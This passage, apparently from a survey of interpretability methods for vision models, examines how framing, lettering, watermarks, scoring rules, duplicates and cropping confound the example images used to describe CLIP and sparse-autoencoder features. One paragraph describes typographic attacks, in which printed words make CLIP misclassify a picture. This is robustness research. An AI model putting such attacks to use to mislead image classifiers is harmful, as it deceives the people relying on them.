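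Van Hoorick and Vondrick trained their network for this one task, so their result shows that photographs contain this information, but not that other networks use it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that general-purpose image networks systematically record how a picture was taken and processed, even when people cannot see the difference, and that this information is easy to recover from the networks' activity. These traces can also improve or worsen the networks' recognition of content, depending on whether they occur with the right label or the wrong one. The information could still be spread across many features, so any particular feature might not respond to it.

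### Centre bias in CLIP

The most direct evidence that a network's response depends on framing concerns the habit of centring the object. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-family image-and-text networks on 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a table or chair. Each network had to choose the best of four descriptions, and the right answer named both the object and the furniture. The researchers counted the 105 photographs with the object on the furniture as centred and the other 313 as off-centre.

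Every network did worse on the off-centre pictures. The drops ranged from 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's larger CLIP model (94.2% to 76.7%) to 56 points for one recent variant (89.5% to 33.5%). But an object on the floor beside a chair can also be smaller or partly in shadow, so position may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers therefore made a second test set with the object's size fixed. They placed each small picture of an object on a textured canvas twice, once in the central cell of a 7 × 7 grid and once in a random cell on the outer ring, so that only the position changed within each pair. For the four networks tested on both sets, the average gap with the smallest objects was 3.45 points, compared with about 36 points on the photographs. The larger gap cannot be attributed entirely to size, because the tests differ in other ways and accuracy on the small objects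 was low at both positions (25.5% in the centre and 22.1% at the edge). The controlled result is better evidence that position matters, but it supports a much smaller effect.

Chew and colleagues also looked at what the network's final summary of an image contains. They used SpLiCE, a method that rewrites the summary vector $x$ as a weighted sum of concept words:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - x \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

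Each column of $C$ is CLIP's vector for one word, and the second term pushes most of the weights $w$ to zero. For a picture of a table with a dog in the centre, "dog" had a weight of 0.0335 and "puppy" 0.0182, both among the top eight words. When the dog was at the edge, neither word was in the top eight, but "table" still came first.

The researchers say the dog concept vanishes completely, but the printed list shows only that its weight was at most 0.0072, the weight of the eighth word. When they drew a red circle around the dog, "dog" returned to the top eight with a weight of 0.0053, which would have been too low to appear in the earlier list. The return of "pets", at 0.0261, is clearer evidence that the circle helped.

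They trace the loss to the way CLIP combines information from image patches. Many versions have an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches to summarise the image. In the examples they show, the class token draws mostly on the centre of the image in the last layer, while the patch vectors still carry information about objects near the edge.

To test this explanation, they stopped the class token from attending to itself and scaled up its attention to the patches to compensate. Accuracy on off-centre photographs rose by 8.9 points on average, but the gap shrank only from about 36 points to 32 and barely changed on the size-controlled test. The adjustment keeps the relative weights of the patches the same, so it does not directly test whether too much weight on the central patches causes the bias.

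Whether position is a confound can therefore depend on where in the network a researcher measures the feature. Suppose a dog feature is a direction in CLIP's final summary of the image, and all its examples show a dog in the middle. This could be because photographers tend to centre their subjects, but the feature might also activate less when the dog is near the edge. In that case position is not a confound, and "dog near the centre" is a better description than "dog". A dog feature measured on individual patches in an earlier layer might not weaken near the edge in this way.

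### What each kind of feature predicts

The three kinds of feature that could explain a grid of centred bicycles on plain backgrounds differ only on pictures that the grid leaves out. If "the framing" stands for any property that the examples share, the activations would be:

| The feature responds to | Bicycle with the framing | Bicycle without it | Other object with the framing | Other object without it |
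|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | high | high | low | low |
| The framing | high | low | high | low |
| Only the two together | high | low | low | low |

Every picture in the grid belongs to the first column. What counts as changing only the framing depends on the property.

Object size can make a feature that responds to bicycles look like one that responds to close views. If a feature responds to bicycles at any distance, its activation on the patches that show the bicycle should stay about the same as the bicycle gets smaller, until too little detail remains. A feature that responds to close views should activate as much on a teapot that fills the frame as on a bicycle that does. Scoring each image by its mean activation over all patches can hide this difference. If each bicycle patch has an activation of 4 and all the others have zero, a bicycle covering 60% of the picture gets a mean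 of 2.4, while one covering 10% gets 0.4. The top-scoring images for a plain bicycle feature would then be close-ups, so it is better to compare the activations of the bicycle patches themselves.

Networks respond differently to distant objects. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), an operator held objects in front of a robot and moved them slowly away. A network trained on ImageNet recognised the objects up close but not far away. The study attributes this to ImageNet's images, where objects usually appear large, but a distant object also covers fewer pixels, so the failure could partly be due to lost detail.

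When an object moves across the frame without changing size, the region where a content feature is highly active should move with it, and the activation should stay about as strong. A feature for centred subjects should stay active in the middle of the frame whatever object is there, and its activation should fall when the middle is empty. If a channel in a convolutional network represents a content feature, its highest activation should change little unless the object reaches the edge of the frame. The CLIP results show why researchers should not assume the same stability in a vector that summarises the whole image.

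Viewpoint is harder to isolate because turning an object changes which parts are visible. A mug feature should respond whether the handle points left or right, and a feature for side views should also respond to a shoe or a car in profile. But a feature that detects handles may become inactive when the mug's body hides the handle, which would look like sensitivity to viewpoint.

Tests of orientation often use three-dimensional computer models. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of such models, tested CLIP networks on 12 random views of each object against the same uniform background. The networks recognised at least one of the 12 views much more often than they recognised a single random view. Some difference is inevitable, since 12 views give a network more chances than one. Because the object and background stay the same, the result still shows that recognition depends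 on orientation, but it does not show that the usual photographic angle is always best.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tests the effect of rotation more directly. It compares upright and rotated views of the same object, both without a background, so only the rotation can cause a difference. The researchers chose half of the images because those images fooled one particular network. This selection could make networks in general look worse, so the researchers also report results for the other half separately.

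The table applies directly to backgrounds, with a bicycle in a busy street as the case without the framing. Ordinary photographs rarely allow a comparison this clean. *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context* shows that photographs of skateboards usually include a person and share similar viewpoints, and that a typical classifier relies on the person to recognise the skateboard. The few pictures of a skateboard alone have more varied viewpoints. A researcher who selects those pictures to remove the person therefore also changes the viewpoint.

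### Photographs with assigned viewpoints and backgrounds

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the *ObjectNet* dataset of photographs to break the links between objects and their usual backgrounds and viewpoints. They asked thousands of crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Each picture had a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and object rotation (one of 50). An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. The workers never saw an example photograph, so they had no layout to copy.

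ObjectNet contains 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, kept after a manual check of 95,824. Each picture comes with a record of its assigned room, camera angle and rotation. Six networks trained on ImageNet were 40–45% less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

Researchers dispute how much of that drop comes from the controls. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the test gave the networks whole scenes with several objects, so they had to find the right object as well as recognise it. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that the networks had trained on less cluttered pictures, but still considers ObjectNet valuable for its range of viewpoints and rotations. Barbu and colleagues say that most objects are near the centre of the image and many of the backgrounds are fairly tidy.

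Barbu and colleagues support their explanation with a breakdown by room, camera angle and rotation. For each kind of object, they ranked the rooms by how well a network did in them, then averaged the rankings over all kinds. The best and worst rooms differed by about 15 percentage points, as did the best and worst camera angles. They argue that if these properties made no difference, the results would be fairly even.

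Ranking rooms by their results creates a gap between the best and worst rooms even if the room has no effect. There are about 160 pictures of each kind of object, so about 40 per room. If a network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, its overall accuracy in this test, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points on average. For the three camera angles, the gap would be about 10 points. Chance probably contributes somewhat less than this because accuracy varies widely between kinds of object. Even so, the breakdown is weak evidence that the room mattered, and only slightly better evidence that the camera angle did.

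This problem does not affect ObjectNet's use as an image pool. Its 313 kinds of object include bicycles, so a researcher can choose two rooms in advance, such as kitchens and bedrooms, and compare a feature's average activation for bicycles in each. In an ordinary pool, the few photos of bicycles in kitchens may show unusual bicycles or have been taken for unusual reasons. ObjectNet assigned rooms at random, so a clear difference should come from the room or from something that goes with it, such as the lighting. The same comparison for teapots and chairs fills in the table's columns for those objects.

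With 40 pictures in each room, a difference in average activation between rooms must be nearly half a standard deviation to clearly exceed noise. Combining many kinds of object can reveal smaller effects, but only if the feature responds to the room in the same way for all of them. There are too few pictures for much finer comparisons, since four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, nearly four times the number of pictures for each kind of object.

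ObjectNet's terms of use forbid updating any network on its images, so a researcher may run an existing SAE on them but not train a new one. Every image also has a red border one pixel wide, marking it as test material. Unless the researcher removes the border before searching for example images, the whole pool will share this added presentation property.

The published tests on ObjectNet measure how accurately networks recognise objects, which is only indirect evidence about single features. The dataset also cannot settle questions about distance or position, because the randomised instructions did not specify how far away workers should stand, and workers mostly put the object in the middle of the image.

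## Lettering, logos and watermarks as confounds

Lettering is harder to interpret than distance or background because it often names what the picture shows. The word "bicycle" on a shop sign is good evidence that there is a bicycle nearby, whereas a plain wall is not. Networks that learn from captioned web images also learn to recognize written words. If all of a feature's top images contain the same word, the feature may respond mainly to the word, or it may respond to something else that usually appears with the word.

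### Text in web images

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that 54.6% of the images it examined from LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web images, contained text. It sorted the images into 100 clusters by visual similarity and found text in every cluster. When an image contained text, about 60% of the captions repeated at least one of its words exactly. Multiplying the two shares suggests that a network could match about a third of the images to their captions at least partly by reading. Captions were more likely to repeat large lettering, so reading probably helped most with posters and product labels.

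CLIP learns by matching images to captions, so recognising text in the images helps it during training. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suggest in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that CLIP confuses words with objects because signs and labels often appear next to the things they name.

Some lettering in a grid is therefore normal. If the pool resembles LAION-2B and its bicycle pictures contain text as often as its other pictures, a bicycle feature that does not respond to text will have about 11 pictures with text in its top 20. The number could be much higher if many of the bicycle pictures are advertisements.

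### Four explanations for a grid of posters

Suppose a feature's top 20 images are all posters for bicycle shops. Each shows a bicycle under the word "BICYCLE" in heavy capitals, inside a wide coloured border. The feature may respond to the shapes of the letters, the meaning of the word, the bicycle, or the layout of the poster. In their simplest forms, these hypotheses predict the following activations:

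| The feature responds to | Photo of a bicycle, no text | "BICYCLE" alone on white | Poster with a nonsense word instead | Poster with the word in another typeface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shapes | low | high | high if any lettering will do, otherwise low | high if it tolerates different strokes, otherwise lower |
| The word's meaning | low | high | low | high |
| The depicted bicycle | high | low | high | high |
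| The poster layout | low | low | high | high |

The lettering is a confound if the feature responds to the depicted bicycle, but if the feature responds to the letters or the word, the confound is the bicycle, as the bird was for the feature that responded to branches. A layout feature may need a block of lettering at the top, but the letters can spell anything.

A feature can also respond to a subject in both pictures and writing. Such a feature would be active for all four test images, including the poster with the nonsense word, because that poster still shows a bicycle. Only the image with just the word distinguishes it from a feature that responds only to pictures of bicycles.

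The nonsense word cannot show whether a feature responds to the spelling of "bicycle" or to its meaning, because either kind of feature would become less active. A better test uses other real words, such as "icicle", which is spelled more like "bicycle", and "bike", which means the same thing. Similarity in spelling can be measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. "Icicle" is two steps from "bicycle" and "bike" is four. A spelling feature should be more active for "icicle" than for "bike", and a meaning feature should show the opposite pattern.

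### Neurons that respond to things and their names

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the study behind OpenAI's spider neuron, ran the word-alone test on many neurons in the last convolutional layer of four early CLIP models. For each neuron, the researchers looked at the top dataset images, pictures generated to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when printed as images.

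Some neurons responded to meaning. One for the colour yellow also responded to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", whose spellings are too different for letter shapes to explain the result. A neuron for happiness responded to smiles and to words like "joy". By contrast, a face neuron in Inception v1, an older network, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. Lettering in a grid therefore deserves more attention if the network learned from captions, although this comparison includes only one neuron from one older network.

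Other CLIP neurons responded to spelling. The activation of an "-ing" detector depended roughly on a string's Levenshtein distance from its target, and the neuron still responded when the text was rotated or resized. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent text it cannot fully read.

They judged 38 of 50 sampled neurons (76%) interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but partly interpretable, and 6% remained unexplained. These judgements relied partly on whether the examples looked coherent, and the BERT study found that examples for random directions often look coherent too.

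Goh and colleagues studied a neuron for Donald Trump in more detail. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. They also searched the web for photographs of 11 people, including Trump, giving a speech at a microphone, and kept only clear pictures of each person's face. The shared setting made the framing more similar and gave better evidence that the person mattered. It did not rule out lettering, because a politician's lectern often carries a name or a slogan, and they describe filtering the photographs only for faces.

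Text in an image can also change CLIP's final answer. In a *typographic attack*, someone adds words to a picture to make a model misclassify it. When researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI reports that a finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and that activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

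### Separating spelling from the subject

Materzyńska and colleagues asked whether CLIP represents written words and the things they name in the same way. They first used the image encoder alone to match each photograph to a picture of the correct word on a white background. It correctly matched 15.6% of photographs of 365 kinds of scene and 10.6% of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Random guessing would score 0.27% and 0.1% (the paper's table prints these the wrong way round). CLIP's image encoder links the written word to the subject, but only loosely. When they instead gave the names as text to CLIP's text encoder, the scores were 37.3% and 56.7%.

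Given a picture of a nonsense word made of three to eight random letters, CLIP picked the matching typed string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. The random strings had no meaning and had probably never appeared in its training images, so CLIP must have encoded something about their spelling.

To separate the two abilities, Materzyńska and colleagues trained two matrices that convert CLIP's 512-number summary of an image into a shorter vector. The training data combined ordinary photographs, printed words, and photographs with words printed on them. The "learn to spell" matrix brought images with the same spelling together and pushed apart those that matched only in subject, leaving 64 numbers. The "forget to spell" matrix did the reverse and left 256. During training, they also penalised

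$$\lVert I - WW^{\top} \rVert$$

where $W$ is the matrix and $I$ the identity matrix. This keeps the directions it measures nearly perpendicular and of equal length, so that the matrix selects part of CLIP's summary without distorting it much. Accuracy on new images was:

| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the object in a photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
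| Recognise it with a nonmatching word printed on top | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Match a picture of a real word to the typed word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match a picture of a nonsense word to the typed string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

The near-zero scores are unsurprising, since training deliberately removed those abilities. The abilities each matrix kept are more informative. The "forget to spell" matrix preserved most object recognition after removing nearly all the reading, but printing a word on the photograph still reduced its accuracy by about 10 points.

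The matrices were trained only on computer-printed text but also worked on real lettering. On 180 photographs of everyday objects with misleading written labels, "forget to spell" raised object recognition from 49.4% to 77.2%. For words cropped from photographs, including street scenes, the 64 numbers from "learn to spell" were enough to identify the right word out of 1,000 in 64.6% of cases, compared with 69.4% for the full summary. CLIP's representation of spelling must therefore work across many typefaces.

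All these results concern CLIP's summary as a whole. The summary can contain separable information about spelling and subject even if an individual feature mixes them, as the yellow neuron appears to do.

### SAE features for text

More recent studies look for individual features that respond to lettering. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, added misleading words to photographs of 100 kinds of object, then compared each SAE feature's average activation with and without the text. They selected the features

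$$F = \{\,j : \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{no text}}[f_j] + \tau\,\}$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $\tau = 1$. They also added features with similar directions, which may not have passed the test themselves. The final set contained 495 of the SAE's 49,152 features, or about 1%.

Both versions show the same objects against the same backgrounds, so comparing them gives much better evidence than a grid of lettered images. But the average favours features that respond to many different words. If the added words came evenly from the 100 object names, a feature for the word "tiger" would respond to about one altered image in 100. Its activation on those images would have to rise by 100 to raise its average by 1. The test could also select features that respond to any overlay, since a blank label might activate them just as much.

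Joseph and colleagues then set the selected features to zero. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on the photographs of everyday objects from Materzyńska and colleagues, and from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67% on the two other test sets. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. On its own, this method beat the previous best on only one of the three sets, by 67% to 66%, or about one image in a set of 110, although Joseph and colleagues claim the best results against typographic attacks.

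In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model to have sparse features from the start, so it needed no SAE. They expanded its image and text summaries to 55,296 entries and replaced negative values with zero. In the version they studied most closely, about 0.47% of the entries were active at once. Each entry is a feature that both pictures and typed words can activate.

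To name a feature, researchers ranked 98,619 typed words and 80,000 random web images by how strongly they activated it. For the features named "dog" and "cat", the top images included realistic photographs, abstract logos and pictures of text. If a photograph without text and a picture of the word without an animal both rank near the top, neither the animal nor the lettering is necessary to activate the feature. A logo is weaker evidence because it often combines a drawing with a name, so a researcher would have to remove one to see whether the other is enough. The examples are a small selection, so they do not show how many features behave this way.

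The naming method can mislead. Typed words go through the text encoder, which receives no information about typefaces or poster layouts. A feature that responds to the layout of a poster will still have a word that activates it most, and the method would name it after that word. For a feature called "British", the top words were mostly cities, which would have been a poor description on their own because the top images showed money, buildings and food.

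### Attention heads that read

In a vision transformer, *attention heads* move information between patches, and each head computes how much to take from every patch. Liu, Ye and colleagues looked for the heads that carry information about text in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). They studied five CLIP models of different sizes, all trained on LAION-2B, and focused on the last fifth of each model's layers.

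They trained a variant of an SAE with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belonged to one head. To test whether text activated a feature, they squeezed each image into 80% of its width or height and printed a word in the space this left. They then calculated how the feature's activation would change if the head paid slightly more attention to each patch. For patch $j$, this is

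$$\nabla_j = a_j\,(g_j - b), \qquad b = \sum_i a_i g_i$$

where $a_j$ is the head's current attention to the patch, $g_j$ is how strongly the patch's information favours the feature, and $b$ is the weighted average over all patches. The text score, called nTAS, compares the average positive value in the lettered strip, $T_{\text{text}}$, with the average in the rest of the picture, $T_{\text{rest}}$:

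$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{T_{\text{text}}}{T_{\text{text}} + T_{\text{rest}}}$$

A score near 1 means that the lettered strip contributes most to the feature, and a score near 0 means that the rest of the picture does. In the smallest model, two features scored 0.92. The top images for high-scoring features included product labels, book covers, engraved plaques and watermarked stock photographs. These pictures had little in common apart from the text, and the scores indicate that the text itself contributed most to the features.

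Liu and colleagues then averaged the scores of each head's features and silenced the heads with unusually high averages. This raised the models' average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.7% on ImageNet pictures to which they had added misleading text with an image editor. On ordinary pictures, average accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%. The added text included neon signs, speech balloons and engraved metal plates, so these heads respond to more than one style of lettering.

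The test always puts text in a strip at the edge, so it might find heads that respond to borders. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with other things in the strip. They compared each version's ranking of the heads with a ranking by how much silencing each head alone improved accuracy on lettered pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly.

| Contents of the strip | Small model (ViT-B/16) | Larger model (ViT-H/14) |
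|---|---|---|
| Real words | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.622 | 0.385 |
| Patch of texture | 0.37 | at most 0.175 |
| Solid colour or blank | about 0.55 | at most 0.175 |

Scrambled characters worked at least as well as real words in both models, so the test finds heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it means anything. In the larger model, other overlays worked much less well, so layout is an unlikely explanation. In the small model, a blank strip worked almost as well as a word, so some of its apparent reading heads may respond to borders in general, and layout remains a plausible explanation for their features.

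These correlations describe whole heads, and the features within a head can be more selective. In another test, Liu and colleagues printed words from a set of 100 on 2,500 images. In one layer of the small model, 69% of the features that responded to text had the same word on at least five of their top ten images. If the features responded equally to every word, and each word was equally common, fewer than one in 100,000 would have this much repetition. Most of these features must therefore respond to particular words or patterns of letters. The top images for one feature contained "Tamron", a maker of camera lenses, and "Tabor". The similar spelling and different meanings suggest that the feature responds to letter shapes, although this is a single example from a figure.

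Shared words can also make a grid seem more coherent than it is. A common measure, the Clarity Score, is the average CLIP similarity between a feature's top images. When the researchers printed the 100 words on the images, features whose top images shared a word scored higher, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90, partly because CLIP's similarity scores reflect printed words. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which is trained without captions, largely avoided this problem. Qin and colleagues also used CLIP to calculate Clarity, so shared lettering may have raised some of their scores.

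### Watermarks that a model uses

In the best-known watermark problem, a classifier trained on PASCAL photographs learned to use a source tag as evidence of a horse, because many of the horse pictures carried one. The chest X-ray neuron that responded to a hospital's markings is a similar case. Both are *shortcuts*, not confounds, because the model actually depends on the mark.

Suppose an image pool contains 500 horse photographs, 100 of which have a source tag, and no other pictures have one. A feature that responds only to horses would have about four tagged pictures in its top 20. A feature that responds only to the tag would have 20, but all of them would also show horses. A reader would probably call both features "horse", and for the tag feature the horse would be the confound.

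A classifier might recognise horses using two features, one that responds to horses and one that responds to a tag in the photographs. If removing the tag from a photograph lowered its "horse" score, a researcher could conclude that the classifier used the tag. But the horse feature's activation would stay the same, so adding the tag to that feature's description would be wrong.

A feature can also respond to text without affecting the model's answers. In the vision network of InternVL3.5, a model that answers questions about images, Liu and colleagues found a feature whose top images showed typewriter keys, keyboard keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal. Silencing the attention heads they had selected as text-reading barely changed the model's accuracy, even on pictures with misleading text. The lettering in those images probably shows what the feature responds to, but it isn't evidence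 that the model uses text as a shortcut.

Watermarks are also easy to miss. A small tag in the corner may cover only a few patches, so the tagged photograph could rank very low when images are sorted by mean activation. Even if the photograph reached the grid, the tag might be too small to notice beside the horse.

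## Ranking, cropping and hand-picking

The way a researcher turns a feature's activations into one score per picture can affect whether pictures with a small watermark appear in the grid of example images. The researcher then decides how far down the ranking to look, what to do with copies of the same photograph, how much of each picture to show, and which features to print. Any of these choices can give the example images a common look that has little to do with the feature.

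### Maximum and average scores

*Viraliency* (2017), a study of what makes pictures spread online, describes a family of scoring rules. If $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the activations at an image's positions, sorted from highest to lowest, the top-$N$ average is

$$S_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{(j)}$$

With $N = 1$ this is the maximum, and with $N$ equal to the number of positions it is the ordinary average.

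Suppose a feature responds to bicycles at any distance, and its activation varies only with the lighting. Three invented pictures, each with 16 patches, could then have these scores:

| Picture | Patch activations | Maximum | Top-4 average | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a bicycle | 12 patches at 4, the rest at 0 | 4 | 4 | **3** |
| Bicycle across the road | 4 patches at 6, the rest at 0 | 6 | **6** | 1.5 |
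| Street with a distant bicycle | 1 patch at 9, the rest at 0 | **9** | 2.25 | 0.56 |

Each rule ranks a different picture first, and the maximum and the average put the three pictures in opposite orders. If ranking by the average filled a grid with close-ups, the framing confound would come from the scoring rule, even if the pool contained bicycles at every distance.

The maximum avoids this preference for large subjects, but it depends on a single patch, so one odd patch can put a picture at the top and the reader may not notice. A top-$N$ average is less fragile, but someone has to choose $N$, which *Viraliency* calls tedious. A suitable $N$ for a corner watermark would be far too small for a brick wall. It is easier to print one grid for the maximum and another for the average. If close-ups fill only the average grid, the scoring rule is probably the reason.

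### Looking below the top of the range

The top 20 images in a pool of 50,000 make up 0.04% of it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect on the network. Inputs with lower activations are often very different from the top ones, which do not reliably predict them. The paper therefore describes a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts.

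A grid of top images also exaggerates small differences in activation. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 bicycle pictures in a pool have a plain background, and a plain background raises a bicycle feature's activation by half a standard deviation. If the activations follow a bell curve within each group, about 12 of the top 20 pictures will have plain backgrounds, compared with about six in a random draw of 20. With an increase of a full standard deviation, about 17 will. The feature does respond to the background, so the background isn't a confound here, but "bicycle on a plain background" would still be a poor description of a feature that also activates for the other 700 bicycles.

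Sampling from the whole range of activations would reveal those bicycles. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a text model. For each feature, a language model reads up to ten of the highest-scoring examples, plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and writes a description. A second language model then tests the description on separate articles, using up to 50 examples that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. Sampling images the same way would give a grid of up to 30 pictures, with the bicycles in busy streets further down.

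The lowest quarter is the hardest to interpret. If it shows a mixture of unrelated things, the feature may respond to all of them, or its weak activations may be mostly noise. The activation next to each picture helps readers see where a description fails. A description that fits the upper three quarters and fails only near zero is still useful.

Another approach is to show a language model high- and low-activating images side by side and ask what distinguishes them, as in one of the prompts in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026). This exposes a confound only if the low-activating images also have the presentation property. If the top images are bicycles on plain backgrounds and the others are crowded kitchens, the bicycle and the background both distinguish them. A teapot on a plain background would be a more useful contrast.

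### Grouping images by type

Even a sample from the whole range can miss a rare kind of image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, sorted images into groups so that each kind would be represented. They began with neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for one class, such as "grocery store".

For every class, they recorded the network's 4,096-number summary of each of the roughly 1,300 training images. They placed the images on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided them into ten groups using k-means. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and repeatedly adjusted the pixels of each average to raise the neuron's activation.

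For the "grocery store" neuron, this produced separate pictures of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. If the neuron activated slightly more for fruit than for the others, its top 20 images might all show fruit. A reader who called it a fruit detector could see the mistake from the class label, but neurons in the middle of a network have no labels.

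Many of the other groups differed in presentation. Those for the "pool table" neuron showed close views of balls on green felt, a table against a white background, and tables in dark rooms. Those for the "bow tie" neuron showed ties on white backgrounds, on one or two people, and on cats. If a neuron is strongly active for all of its groups, a white background in its top images is probably not necessary to activate it.

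The groups alone do not show this, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the images by class, not by activation. The groups show what pictures of bow ties look like, whether or not the neuron responds to each kind. The generated pictures connect the groups to the neuron only loosely. For example, when the procedure started from stuffed peppers, it drew whole peppers, perhaps because the neuron ignores the stuffing. A researcher can check a grid of photographs by printing several from each group with their activations.

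For neurons in earlier layers, the researchers grouped the 1,000 images with the highest activations out of 50,000. This can be too many. The 50,000 images cover 1,000 classes, with about 50 images each, so a neuron that responds to only one class would have about 950 images of other things in its groups. k-means would still return ten groups because the researchers set that number by hand. They describe finding the true number of groups as an open question.

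### Copies of the same photograph

Two copies of a photograph have nearly the same activation, so they appear next to each other in the ranking. They also share a background, a camera distance and any lettering. Suppose 70% of the bicycle pictures in a pool have plain backgrounds. The probability that 20 independent bicycle pictures all have plain backgrounds is less than one in 1,000, but it rises to about one in six if the 20 pictures are four copies each of five independent photographs.

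*Improving Computer Vision Interpretability* (2024) warns that duplicates can inflate the apparent importance of features, and reports removing 127,769 duplicates from its images. Duplicates can be even more common in web collections. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) found 625 to 682 million among about two billion images, depending on the method. The researchers checked these matches against CLIP's similarity scores rather than by eye, so the true number is uncertain.

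Most readers would notice two identical pictures in a grid, but other copies are harder to recognise. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) distinguishes exact duplicates, whose pixels are almost identical, from near-duplicates, which come from the same camera shot, and from very similar images, which show different content but look alike at first glance. To build *MONET* (2026), a collection of captioned images, researchers first removed repeated web addresses and images with matching perceptual hashes, short codes based on an image's overall appearance. These codes miss many copies that someone has flipped, cropped or recoloured, so the researchers also used a network trained to recognise copies and removed pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75. Together, these steps removed 8.0% of the images.

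*MONET* deliberately kept images that were related but distinct, such as different frames from the same series. That makes sense for training data, which benefits from variety, but a grid of frames from one photo session could show ten bicycles against the same wall. A stricter rule would allow only one picture from each photographer or website, if the pool includes each image's source.

Removed copies can still be useful. If one copy of a photograph has a watermark and another does not, the two are close to a matched pair for testing whether the watermark affects the feature.

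Ranking patches instead of whole images can create the same problem without any duplicate files.

### Whole images, crops and overlays

A whole image shows everything that could have activated the feature, but also much that did not. Crops and heat overlays direct the reader to the active patches. Ferrando and colleagues do the same by masking the inactive ones.

Cropping also hides how the photographers framed their pictures. If the researcher cuts out a small square around the most active patch and enlarges it, every bicycle appears as a centred close-up. Colour overlays keep the framing, but if the researcher scales the colours separately for each picture, a barely active patch can look as red as a strongly active one.

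A crop can misrepresent a feature that uses more of the image than the crop shows. A neuron in an early convolutional layer receives input only from a limited window, called its receptive field, so a crop of exactly that window leaves out nothing the neuron receives. Nguyen and colleagues displayed their images at this size. A vision transformer has no such window, because its patches exchange information.

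Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how much SAE features in CLIP depend on what surrounds a patch. They enlarged each image slightly and took two crops from it, one shifted diagonally from the other by one patch. In a network with a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 169 of their 196 patches. The shared patches have identical pixels, but their positions in the frame and the strip of image around them differ.

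The researchers then compared the feature's activations on the shared patches. They scaled the two activation maps, $M_1$ and $M_2$, to sum to 1, and calculated the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how far activation has to move to turn one map into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score is the average over the feature's five top images, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, $d$:

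$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5d}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

One feature scored 0.017, so its activation barely moved. Another scored 0.322, which means that its activation moved by almost a third of the diagonal on average after a shift of only one patch. Ro and colleagues divided the features at a gap in the distribution of scores, and called those below it local and those above it global:

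| CLIP model | Local features | Global features | Share that are global |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
| ViT-L/14 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

They found a similar division in three other families of vision transformer, one of them trained without captions or labels.

Removing the local features from the smallest model's activity lowered its score for labelling the objects in a scene from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global features barely changed the score, at 26.0. This supports the idea that local features carry information about particular places in an image, although the comparison is uneven because the model has more than twice as many local features as global ones.

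Cropping works poorly for the global features. They are most active on a few patches with unusually large vectors, which earlier research found mainly in plain background areas. These patches seem to store information about the whole image and lose much of the detail about their own part of it. In the smallest model, the global features had an average activation of 83.5 on these patches and 1.7 on the others. If a researcher ranks images by maximum activation and crops around the strongest patch, the grid for such a feature could show 20 crops of empty sky. A reader might call it a sky feature, even though the crops removed whatever activated it.

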